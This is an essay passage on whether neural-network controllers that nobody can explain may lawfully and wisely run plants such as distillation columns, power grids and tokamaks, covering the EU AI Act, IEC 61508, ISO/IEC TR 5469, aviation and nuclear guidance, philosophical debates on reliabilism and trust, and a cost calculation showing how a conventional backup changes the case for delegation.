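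The calculation assumes that the override works. At Three Mile Island, C was very large because cutting the injection removed water the core needed. In the final seconds of the Iberian blackout, h was close to zero because nobody could act in time. A law or company policy that only puts a person beside the switch does not change C or h.

An operator who can't follow a controller may still have information the controller lacks. For example, a worker may have just reported a leak, or the operator may know that a technician is repairing one of the sensors. The operator can use this information to judge the controller's move without understanding how it was chosen. The Lion Air captain did this when he saw the nose going down and knew he hadn't commanded it.

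## What regulators and safety standards require

The European Union's AI Act requires that a person oversee any system it classes as high-risk and be able to stop it. The Act also specifies what that person must be able to understand, but it doesn't require an explanation for every command the system issues. Most other rules for industrial machinery focus more on whether the plant stays safe when the AI is wrong.

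### The EU AI Act

The central provision is the European Commission's *Article 14*, on human oversight. The supplier of a high-risk system must enable its overseers "to properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" and to monitor its operation. *EU AI Act human oversight* lists five abilities, which also include resisting over-reliance on the system, interpreting its output, overriding it, and stopping it in a safe state. The organisation that uses the system must give overseers the competence, training and authority to do this.

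*Translational model for Human Oversight measures* (2021) quotes the stricter first draft of Article 14, which required overseers to "fully understand" the system. Taken literally, that would have excluded most neural networks. The adopted wording doesn't exclude them, because people can learn a controller's capacities and limitations by testing it. Choi and colleagues showed that their simulated plasma controller treats every energy reading as accurate and performs poorly when its actuators reach their limits. An overseer who knows this has much of the understanding Article 14 requires, even without examining the controller's weights.

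Article 13 requires enough transparency for the user to interpret the system's output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe any features that help explain the output, but only "where applicable", so a system may have none. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that affect them, but that right excludes critical infrastructure.

The Act requires oversight as well as good test results. A backup can help meet a separate requirement for robustness, and it may be the only way to meet the requirement for a safe stop. For example, switching off the controller of a very tall plasma doesn't bring the plasma to a safe state. Article 14 requires oversight only "as appropriate and proportionate", which leaves some room for machines too fast for anyone to override, but nobody yet knows how much.

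*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance tests can't easily establish whether oversight is effective. An inspector would find it harder to measure whether an operator "properly understands" a network than how quickly a valve closes.

### Which machines the Act covers, and when

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI safety components used to run road traffic or critical digital infrastructure, or to supply water, gas, heating or electricity. The list doesn't include oil refineries or chemical plants. AI in these plants can still be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, such as pressure equipment, that EU law requires an outside body to assess.

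The Act leaves unclear whether an ordinary controller counts as a safety component. The definition adopted in 2024 includes any component whose failure endangers people or property, which would probably cover a network that controls the voltage on a power grid. But the preamble describes the safety components of infrastructure as systems that protect it directly but aren't needed for it to function, such as water-pressure monitors. That description would exclude voltage control, because a grid needs it to function. A preamble can't override an article, so a grid company would be unwise to rely on the narrower description.

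None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The EU published amendments called the Digital Omnibus in July 2026, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that they are now in force. The law firm Cuatrecasas reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that the duties for the listed uses now begin on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Another firm, VdA, gives 2 August 2028 as the start date for AI built into products or used as their safety component. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* treats machinery as a special case, so it may follow different rules.

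A system put on the market before the duties take effect is exempt from them unless its design later changes significantly. This exemption will be hard to apply to neural networks, because retraining can change every weight without changing the design documents.

### What IEC 61508 says about AI

Accounts differ on what IEC 61508, the standard behind the safety integrity levels (SILs), says about using AI in safety functions. Lundteigen, in *Functional Safety and IEC 61508*, says that the current edition, from 2010, does not permit AI. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) says that the standard practically forbids AI in many critical infrastructures. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by an engineer at the chip maker Analog Devices, says that the standard does not recommend AI above SIL 1 and makes no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1.

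The milder reading seems closer to the text. Lundteigen explains "not recommended" to mean that engineers should avoid the technique but may use it if they can justify it. The entry is also narrower than any of these accounts suggests, because it concerns "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", one technique in a long table on software architecture. Analog Devices quotes another passage from the standard, which states that AI can support supervisory actions "in a very efficient way".

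The real obstacle is the standard's requirements for all safety software. Lundteigen explains that the software must be simple and understandable enough for engineers to verify it fully, and that it must behave predictably. Engineers must also be able to check it against a specification, but a trained network's specification is mostly implicit in its training data. These requirements in effect require engineers and independent assessors to understand the software, but the operator doesn't have to understand the code.

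Field experience can replace some of the analysis, but not this part. Engineers may use failure rates from real operation to decide how much spare hardware a safety function needs. Lundteigen cites a suggestion from the certification company Exida that such data should cover 30 million hours of operation in at least ten different applications. A software upgrade can make the data invalid.

IEC 61508 can acquire legal force even though it isn't a law. OSHA, the US workplace-safety regulator, requires operators of hazardous chemical processes to follow good engineering practice, and it has accepted the American counterpart of the standard's process-industry version as an example of such practice.

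### Inside or outside the safety function

A later document deals with AI directly. ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies, issued the technical report TR 5469 in 2024, and India adopted it unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). It sorts uses of AI by how close they are to the safety function:

| Usage level | Role of the AI |
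|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside the safety system and can make its decisions |
| A2 | Works inside the safety system but can't make its decisions, for example in diagnostics |
| B1, B2 | Helps engineers to develop the safety system |
| C | Stays outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly |
| D | Stays outside, with enough separation that it can't affect the safety function |

It also sorts the technology into three classes. Engineers can assess Class I with existing standards, Class II needs additional methods, and Class III has no known adequate methods. Deep networks usually belong to Class II or III.

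A neural network that runs a distillation column, with a separate conventional system to shut the column down, would be at level C or D. The report's example of level C is an AI technique that changes how often the safety system has to act. A learned controller in the kind of design Littlewood and Strigini recommend would fit this description. At level D, existing standards are enough for any class of technology, and the AI may keep learning while it runs. At the other levels, it must stop learning before installation.

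TR 5469 does not require explanation, calling it "currently impractical" to enforce sufficient explanation for every Class II system. It recommends a documented evaluation of how interpretable the model is. It warns that an explanation of a network's middle layers alone can't justify a claim of safety, because unexplained processes in the other layers may invalidate it. Much of its practical advice concerns conventional backups, and supervisors that keep the AI within limits.

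It also doesn't assume that a human supervisor always helps. In one example, a self-driving car slows down because of black ice. The driver, who hasn't noticed the ice and doesn't know why the car slowed down, takes over.

The current ISO/IEC technical report on AI and functional safety gives information but sets no requirements. Its planned successor, TS 22440 (*Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*), will have a part containing requirements, which ISO/IEC registered as a project in May 2024. Two more parts will contain guidance and examples. The part with examples was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026. Until the series is finished, engineers have little settled guidance for using a neural network inside a safety function. In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, Ladkin (2024) says that how to verify machine-learned software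 in safety-critical use is an open question.

Railway engineers are setting a similar limit. A draft amendment to their software standard, *Railway Applications*, would explicitly acknowledge the potential of machine learning in areas that aren't critical to safety.

### Advice for operators of infrastructure

In December 2025, nine security agencies from seven countries published CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). CISA is the US cybersecurity and infrastructure agency, and operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment.

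The guidance lists lack of explainability as a risk, mainly because people take longer to diagnose faults and recover from them. It advises operators to ask for explanations and to try interpretable models where possible, but says it is an open question whether explainable-AI tools would be adequate for industrial control. It therefore doesn't rely on these tools, and also advises owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, set thresholds for returning to non-AI control, and train staff to check the AI against other sensors or their own senses. It says large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

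CISA wants owners to understand when a system fails, including how its false alarms compare with the number of real faults. This comparison is easy to misjudge. Suppose one reading in 10,000 comes from a real fault, and the AI catches every fault but also raises a false alarm on one healthy reading in 1,000. A million readings then produce 100 real alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so about ten alarms in eleven are false. An operator can understand and act on this ratio without knowing how the network works.

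All of this is voluntary, as the document says. It recommends a human in the loop, yet warns that when AI controls equipment directly, problems can escalate before operators notice. It only partly resolves this difficulty by adding safety thresholds and points at which a person has to step in, since these suit a waterworks better than a plasma.

### Aircraft and reactors

EASA, the EU's aviation regulator, comes closest to asking for real explanations. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning defines explainability as giving people understandable, reliable and relevant information, with suitable detail and timing, about how an AI application produces its results. Pilots and air traffic controllers need enough information to use the output as they work, while engineers, certifiers and accident investigators need more and have longer to study it.

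Even so, EASA expects that people won't always be able to open the black box far enough. When they can't, the applicant must reduce the remaining risk another way, for instance by having another system supervise the AI. The paper covers AI that assists a person or works with one, and it leaves reinforcement learning for later, so a controller trained like the one on TCV would have no clear route to approval under it.

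In November 2025 EASA published a formal proposal on trustworthy AI, NPA 2025-07, and took comments until February 2026. The proposal isn't binding by itself. But manufacturers can't sell certified aircraft equipment without approval, so they have good reason to follow what the approving body publishes. The EU AI Act largely leaves aircraft to aviation law, which has to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account.

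In a joint paper of September 2024, the Canadian, British and US nuclear regulators wrote that the care an AI system needs depends on what would happen if it failed and on how much autonomy it has. They treat existing nuclear standards as a good starting point, and the paper offers considerations rather than requirements. In October 2024, a review for the US regulator looked for gaps in its existing guides and found that some were written on the assumption that a person performs certain actions.

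Binding rules for reactors are older and don't mention AI. US rules have long required a licensed operator at the controls to know about and consent to any use of equipment that could change a reactor's power. An operator can consent to an action without being able to explain it, but a network that acted many times a second would be too fast for an operator to consent to each action.

Fusion machines are mostly exempt from these reactor rules. Britain has excluded them from nuclear site licensing, and the US regulator decided in 2023 to regulate them under its framework for radioactive materials, which it also applies to particle accelerators.

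### Where an unexplained controller could be lawful

A supplier can meet a vague requirement for understanding by giving a plausible but wrong explanation, and an inspector may not notice. Demonstrated performance is harder to fake, but proving that a machine meets a performance target can take far too long, and the target may not cover the failure that occurs.

The adopted wording of Article 14 refers to capacities and limitations, so it avoids Rao's conflict between powerful systems and complete explanations. An inspector could test compliance, at least roughly, by simulating sensor faults and overloaded actuators and counting how often operators recognise that the controller can no longer be trusted. The Act doesn't prescribe such a test, but the test would reveal more than asking operators whether they understand the system.

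A controller that nobody can explain is easiest to use lawfully in a slow plant with an independent, conventional safety system. The distillation column at ENEOS Materials and Google's cooling system roughly fit this description. In such a plant, none of the rules described here would require anyone to explain the controller's individual actions, but the owner would still have to show that the safety system works without the controller's help and that the controller can't disable it. The AI Act also exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research.

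On a European power grid, such a controller could probably remain lawful after December 2027 if operators knew its limits and could hand over to conventional control. Putting the same network inside the safety function would be much harder. IEC 61508 discourages this, and according to TR 5469, no known method would reduce the risk enough for Class III technology.

The hardest case is a commercial machine that only a neural network can control, such as a future fusion power station with a plasma shape that no conventional controller can hold. Its owner would have to show that losing the plasma would do no serious harm because the walls and shutdown systems could survive it.

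## Whether control may be delegated without an explanation

An owner can be legally free to install a controller that nobody can explain and still be wrong to do it. The argument for installing one usually rests on four claims:

- Somebody has to run the plant.
- Nobody knows a way of running it well that people can understand.
- The AI runs it measurably better than the alternatives would.
- When the AI fails, it does limited harm.

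If all four are true, insisting on an explanation seems to impose a large burden for little benefit. But each is true of only some plants, and opponents of delegation think the list is incomplete.

### Which plants fit the argument

Unlike a power grid, a tokamak doesn't have to run. A chemical company can also choose not to build a plant, as Bainbridge advised for processes that fail too fast and too badly for anyone to catch. Usually it has milder options, such as using a simpler controller or running the plant more slowly. Evonik's operators used to keep the product well inside its quality limit, which used extra steam. A company that doesn't trust a network to control its plant can keep a similar margin and pay for the extra steam.

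If a laboratory rejects a trained network for its tokamak, control stays with an algorithm that engineers wrote and can read. Control was delegated long ago, in the sense that the system already acts without a person approving each action. The laboratory only has to decide whether the network improves control enough to justify being harder to read. On EXL-50U it may not, since ordinary PID control held the plasma about as accurately. The case for a network would be much stronger if no other controller could hold the plasma shape.

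It is hard to establish that no understandable way of running a plant exists. Usually the only evidence is that nobody has found one, and sometimes nobody has looked. In *AI and the expert*, Ross (2022) accepts opacity only if it comes from an inability to explain the system, not from an unwillingness to spend money on trying. The compressed-air network does not yet meet this condition, because Bezold and colleagues never tested the short rule that their explanations suggested. The distillation column in Japan comes closer to meeting it, because conventional control had not managed that part of the process.

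"Measurably better" also depends on what people measure. Operators at Evonik still make the final decision, so the company needs to know how well they and the software perform together. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, discuss a standard called complementarity, which a team meets if it makes smaller errors than either the person or the AI would alone. Suppose operators alone would waste 10% of the steam, the software alone 6%, and the two together 7%. The company could truthfully report a saving over operators alone, even though the operators' corrections increase the waste from 6% to 7%. The standard also sets no minimum level of performance, so a team that wastes 30% meets it if the operators alone would waste 40% and the software alone 35%.

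How much harm a failure does depends mostly on the machine. TCV can survive a disruption, but a few disruptions could ruin ITER, so a network that fails rarely enough to be a reasonable choice for TCV could still be reckless to use on ITER.

### Durán's computational reliabilism

The philosopher Juan Durán thinks people can know that a controller performs well and fails safely without knowing how it works, much as they know that a microscope works. In *Beyond transparency* (2026), he extends computational reliabilism to machine learning. He and Nico Formanek proposed this theory for computer simulations in 2018. According to the theory, a person has good reason to believe an algorithm's output if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that it would produce true outputs most of the time over a suitable range of cases, including cases it has not yet handled.

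Nobody can observe a tendency directly, so people have to judge it from what Durán calls reliability indicators. Some concern technical performance, such as accuracy, testing, the handling of data and the history of similar software. The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients overdoses, did badly on these indicators because its developers had tested the software too little, its error messages were cryptic, and it had no independent safety mechanism. Other indicators concern scientific grounding, meaning whether the algorithm uses established theory and whether people with the right expertise helped build it. The rest are social and include debate, replication and testing by the wider scientific community.

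Durán argues that accuracy alone isn't enough reason to believe a network's output. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network to sort about 1,850 identity photographs into criminals and non-criminals, and reported about 95% accuracy. When they retrained it with random labels, accuracy fell to 48%, so the network had evidently found a real pattern in the photographs. Durán still thinks nobody should believe its classification of a face, because the network has no connection with psychology, social research or anything else people know about crime.

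The TCV controller does well by these indicators. Its typical shape error was under a centimetre, its simulator solved the force-balance equation that physicists use, and another team later controlled a different tokamak in a similar way. The network that predicts tearing on DIII-D has weaker scientific grounding, since it was trained on past discharges and its predictions don't identify a cause.

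Durán also argues that transparency can't provide the justification people want from it. Tracing an output back through the functions that produced it shows how the algorithm reached it, but using those same functions to prove that the output is right would be circular. In the slides for *Hacia una epistemología de algoritmos*, he adds that transparency leads to a regress. Presumably he means that the tool for making an algorithm transparent is often another algorithm, which needs justifying too.

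Durán is right about reading the weights, since an engineer could trace every multiplication behind a coil voltage and still not know whether the voltage was good. But an explanation can also give people a reason to distrust a controller. SHAP showed that the half-trained compressed-air network was relying on the wrong input, which its owner would want to know before the pressure dropped. So transparency isn't sufficient for trust, but engineers may still need it. Durán also doesn't settle how to weigh the indicators or what to do when they conflict.

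### Higher stakes and outside certifiers

The theory doesn't fit a fully automatic plant very well, because a controller's command isn't true or false. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, point out that the theory concerns what people believe, and that a machine's reliability is a separate matter. In a plant, the belief that matters is an owner's or regulator's belief that the controller will keep the process within its limits.

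Schmidt and Blatt use a standard example from philosophy to argue that the basis for that belief must be more reliable when more is at stake. You drive past your bank on a Friday, see a long queue, and decide to come back on Saturday because you remember that it opens then. If a late deposit would cost you a small fine, most people would say you know the bank will be open. If it would be disastrous, they would expect you to check, even though your evidence is the same. Relying on a controller that could poison a town therefore requires much better evidence than relying on one that could spoil a batch of glue.

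Humphreys, whose definition of opacity most of this debate uses, objected to reliabilism on similar grounds, arguing that outrageous errors, even rare ones, can be a reason to stop trusting an algorithm. Durán has replied by proposing conditions meant to prevent such errors, so that the algorithm still counts as reliable. Plant engineers can answer the objection more directly by installing a backup that makes an outrageous command harmless.

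Schmidt and Blatt add that the same output can be reliable evidence for one person and not for another. A rescue robot they helped to study maps radiation in a building. The map is designed for radiation from solid objects, so it may mislead a police officer who doesn't know this and uses it in a contaminated laboratory. Most users can't discover such limits themselves, so Schmidt and Blatt want independent certifiers to look for them. The certifiers would need a "construction model" from the developers that lists the main parts of the system, the crucial design choices, the problems the developers foresee and what they have done about them.

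Engineers can supply this modest kind of transparency even for a network they can't interpret, because they know the reward, the simulator, the range of training conditions and the sensors. At DIII-D, this knowledge was enough to identify a likely gap in the training as the cause of one plasma's drift towards the wall, and a limit on beam power that the simulation had left out as the cause of a disruption.

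### When the plant or the controller changes

Durán accepts that an algorithm can be reliable in one place and not in another. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, had some success in the United States, although reporters found many of the claims for it exaggerated. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations were close to the local doctors' judgement. A controller that has run one distillation column for years may do as badly on another.

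The network may also do badly on the same column, because plants change. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) is mainly about medicine, but the dilemma it describes applies to any trained system. If the owners leave the network alone, it gradually stops matching the conditions it works in. If they retrain it, it may respond differently to the same readings. Hatherley calls it update opacity when even experts can't say why the new version differs from the old. Most explanation tools don't help, because they describe only the current version.

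An update can improve a controller overall and still cause trouble. Suppose the old controller handles 990 of 1,000 test upsets correctly and the new one handles 995. The new one might fix all ten old failures and introduce five of its own. Engineers can measure this with a compatibility score, the share of cases the old version got right that the new one also gets right. Here it is 985 out of 990, or about 99.5%. The other five are upsets that operators have learned to leave to the controller. Hatherley cites experiments by Gagan Bansal and colleagues in which teams of people and AI performed sharply worse after an update until the people learned what the new version did.

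He also doubts that reliabilism can settle a disagreement between a person and a machine, because the more reliable of the two may depend on which cases one counts. A network could do better than operators over a whole year and worse during start-ups, so an operator couldn't decide from the yearly figure whether to defer to it during a start-up. Ferrario and colleagues, who defend reliabilism, accept a related limit. A team's past success is evidence that its next decision will be good, but people can calculate that success only afterwards, and researchers don't yet understand well how it holds up as conditions and software change.

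Durán's appeal to a "suitable range of cases" still requires somebody to decide which new cases resemble the old ones. That takes an understanding of the system being controlled, even if nobody has to explain the controller. Physicists can judge the resemblance fairly well for a plasma. They know that stronger heating changes the pressure and that pressure changes the plasma's shape, so they would not expect a network trained at low pressure to work at high pressure.

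### Trusting a network like a doctor

Most patients can't follow their doctor's reasoning, and nobody thinks them foolish for taking the medicine. John Hardwig argued in 1985 that a layperson can have good reason to believe an expert without having done the inquiry, and even without being able to do it or judge the evidence. Ross thinks people could trust some opaque AI in the same way. A patient's trust rests on medical schools, licensing boards and other experts who would object to a quack. If similar institutions could certify a network, its users might not need to understand it.

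Ross first adapts Hardwig's conditions to AI. They require that neither people nor readable models have done the task on the scale intended, that no readable model could in practice do it, and that nobody can explain the opaque model in the time available. Taken strictly, these conditions exclude some of the best-known learned controllers, because operators already ran the Japanese distillation column by hand and conventional control already handled many of TCV's plasma shapes.

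Ross also offers a looser test in three questions. Could the decision do significant harm or good? If so, could a transparent process do the job equally well? If not, do the benefits of success outweigh both the harm of failing and the harm of not doing the job at all? Read literally, the last question covers the size of the loss but leaves out its probability. Hardly any industrial controller would pass, because an explosion costs more than a year's steam is worth. Ross calls the guidelines deliberately vague, but a plant owner needs to consider how likely an explosion is.

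The comparison with doctors has a more serious weakness. A doctor's reasoning is opaque to patients, but other doctors can follow it, and they examine it when they train and license one another. No one can examine a trained network's reasoning in this way, so certifiers have only its behaviour and what its developers can say about how they built it. Ross sees part of this problem and suggests training several networks with different designs and data and checking whether they agree. That could work for a diagnosis, but it is less useful for a controller, since several different commands can be equally good. In Choi and colleagues' simulated plasma, even a single network reached the same targets with beam powers between 13 and 44 megawatts. Networks trained in the same faulty simulator may also agree because they all make the same mistake.

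People also had a long time to find out which experts to trust. Ross admits that AI has no such history and tentatively suggests counting epochs, or passes through the training data, instead of years. This seems a poor substitute, because a network that makes a thousand passes through a two-week log of a compressed-air plant has still been trained on only two weeks of data.

### The charge of a double standard

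Much human judgement is also opaque, so some philosophers think it unfair to demand more transparency of machines. Ross describes two sides of the dispute. In 2019 John Zerilli and colleagues argued that much proposed regulation would hold AI to a standard of transparency higher than people normally meet, and higher than necessary. Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh argued in 2022 that the standards may well differ and that the higher one is appropriate for AI. Crooked Timber (2026) carried a more economic version of the first view, which held that minds are often opaque to each other, and even to themselves, and that this ignorance is largely practical. On this view, people could weigh the quality of a result against the cost of watching how it was produced.

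Hatherley defends the higher standard by citing several differences between people and machines. Experts can say why they changed their minds, and they are less likely to change their advice drastically because of a trivial difference in what they have been told. One expert also affects far fewer decisions than a program that thousands of organisations use.

These differences vary in importance from plant to plant. Scale is a serious concern for software that runs ten thousand heating systems, but it hardly matters for a single tokamak. An operator's stated reasons may be rationalisations, as Oh says of experts generally, but a colleague can still check a claim such as "I cut the steam because the sample was wet" against the sample.

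For fast machines, it makes more sense to compare a trained controller with a written one than with a person. A laboratory choosing between the two for controlling a plasma should ask whether it holds the trained one to a stricter standard. That would sometimes be hard to justify, because most operators can't follow a large model predictive controller either, and its full table of rules can be too long for anyone to read. But engineers can read that controller's cost function and limits, which it has to apply each time it computes a move. A trained network's reward describes what its trainers wanted, and the network may have learned something slightly different. That is a good reason to test the network more rigorously.

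### What people may lose

The four claims are all about results. Opponents of delegation reply that people need explanations for other purposes, such as challenging a decision, holding someone responsible and learning how things work.

*AI's inherent incomprehensibility is a unique flaw*, an interview from Sweden's Institute for Futures Studies, contrasts loan decisions with weather forecasts. A person who is refused a loan needs a reason to accept the decision or appeal against it, while a forecast can be valuable simply because it is accurate. Most control is closer to the forecast, since nobody needs to appeal against the voltage applied to a coil. But if a grid controller cuts off one district to save the rest, the people who lose power may reasonably want to know why they were chosen. United Nations University's *Rational Opacity* warns that AI in government can make decisions faster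 than any court could review them. For a grid, the practical answer is probably to debate the order of disconnection publicly in advance and give the controller a fixed list.

Responsibility is harder to assign. Suppose a learned controller releases a toxic gas. The supplier trained it to the specification, the manager followed the purchasing procedure, the plant had changed since the training, and the operator had four seconds to react. Everyone can truthfully say they did their part. Pettersen (2026) argues in *When the Creation Becomes Opaque* that responsibility remains despite the complexity, which makes it more necessary to settle who is responsible. People decided to introduce the technology, where to set its thresholds, and whether a person could override it.

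That seems right, and it moves responsibility from the control room to whoever approved the installation. The operator is the most visible person but, with four seconds to act, was the least able to do anything, while the approver had months. The approver deserves blame or credit only if they understood what they were approving. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) asks whether assessors could examine that understanding directly as part of the safety case, the argument that a system is safe enough to use. The paper is about the most capable AI models, but one problem it raises applies to any plant. AI can now write documents that look coherent without anyone having understood the subject, so a manager who signs a 300-page safety case written by software may not have understood any of it.

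The loss of knowledge is slower and easier to miss. In an example from *AI's inherent incomprehensibility is a unique flaw*, someone who knows that scissors work by leverage can make a better pair with longer handles. Google's cooling network learned to exploit cold winter weather, and once the operators had noticed this, anyone could try it in another building without a network. If nobody had noticed, Google would still have had the savings, but nobody else could have learned from them. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) gives a more urgent reason to care, which is that understanding lets a community anticipate, diagnose and correct failures, including failures of the systems it depends on. The knowledge can be spread over many people, as long as somebody holds each part.

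Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, gave the best-known recent warning of this kind in a 2026 *Science* editorial. They write, in a passage Pettersen quotes, that people may come to depend on systems they "can neither adequately understand nor effectively guide". According to TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI*, two of their reasons are that AI systems now design and refine other AI systems, and that AI systems are learning more about people while people understand less about them.

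The part of the warning about AI designing AI applies to plasma controllers, though the part about operators' fears doesn't, because a controller with 38,000 weights learns nothing about them. Engineers at DIII-D could correct their controller because they had chosen its training conditions. If another AI had chosen those conditions, the engineers might not have known where to look. Operators can also become dependent on a controller that works perfectly. After ten years without practice, there may be nobody left at the Japanese plant who can run the column by hand.

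### A million a year against a billion once

Suppose a learned controller would save a plant 1 million a year, in whatever currency, and a serious failure would cost 1 billion. If it fails λ times a year on average, delegation pays as long as

λ × 1 billion < 1 million

so it breaks even at λ = 0.001, or one failure in 1,000 years. By the 3/N rule, the owner would need about 3,000 years without a failure to be 95% confident of doing better than that. Someone content with a rough best estimate might settle for 1,000 years, which is no more practical.

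If engineers add a backup that shuts the plant down safely and limits the loss to 10 million, the break-even rate rises to 0.1 a year. The owner then needs only 30 failure-free plant-years, which ten similar plants could provide in three years. A network that failed once a century would cost the owner 10 million a year on average without the backup and 100,000 with it. The backup therefore turns the network from a bad investment into a good one, even though nobody has learned anything new about the network.

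Changing the assumptions changes the answer a good deal:

| Situation | Extra saving per year | Average loss per failure | Break-even failures per year | Failure-free plant-years needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No backup | 1 million | 1 billion | 0.001 | 3,000 |
| No backup, but a readable rule would save 900,000 | 100,000 | 1 billion | 0.0001 | 30,000 |
| Backup that always works | 1 million | 10 million | 0.1 | 30 |
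| Backup that fails once in 100 emergencies | 1 million | 19.9 million | 0.05 | 60 |

The second row covers the case where the readable rule almost never causes the serious failure. Only the last 100,000 can then be credited to the network, and the evidence needed grows tenfold. This is Rudin's argument for simple models in financial terms, and it is why an owner should try a simple rule before comparing the network with manual operation.

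In the last row, the backup's one failure in 100 contributes as much to the average loss as the other 99 emergencies together. The owner can support that failure rate with about 300 successful tests, if the tests resemble the emergencies the network would cause. An owner who is 95% confident in each of the two figures can be at least 90% confident in both.

Thirty plant-years is still a lot if the network keeps changing. If engineers retrain it every year and each version needs a new record, the owner needs 30 similar plants to finish the test before the next update. An owner with one plant would have to update rarely or find evidence that carries over from one version to the next.

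The record is also useful only if people notice the failures. On a distillation column, laboratory samples soon show when the product is off specification, so a year of running gives operators many chances to catch a bad controller. A grid controller may run for decades before it meets a disturbance it mishandles. The calculation gives a year on either system the same weight, but a year on the column provides much more evidence about the failures that matter.

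Without a cap on the loss, collecting the evidence is itself dangerous, because the owner learns that the failure rate was too high by losing a billion. With the cap, the owner loses 10 million, switches the network off and goes back to the old controller, provided it is still installed and still suits the plant, and somebody still knows how to run it. Owners can check this by running the plant without the network for a few days every year. If they can't run it that way, then regardless of the contract's terms they can no longer reverse the decision to delegate.

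Finally, whoever decides to use the controller may not bear all the losses if it fails. The calculation counts every loss, but a company with assets of 100 million can't lose more than that, and its neighbours bear the rest. From the company's point of view, the uncapped controller therefore breaks even at 0.01 failures a year, ten times the rate that makes sense for everyone together. Naming a responsible manager doesn't correct this if the manager's bonus depends on the million. The named person needs the authority to refuse the controller and to stop it later, and the company needs insurance for the full billion. An insurer liable for the whole amount would again require no more than one failure in 1,000 years, or a backup.
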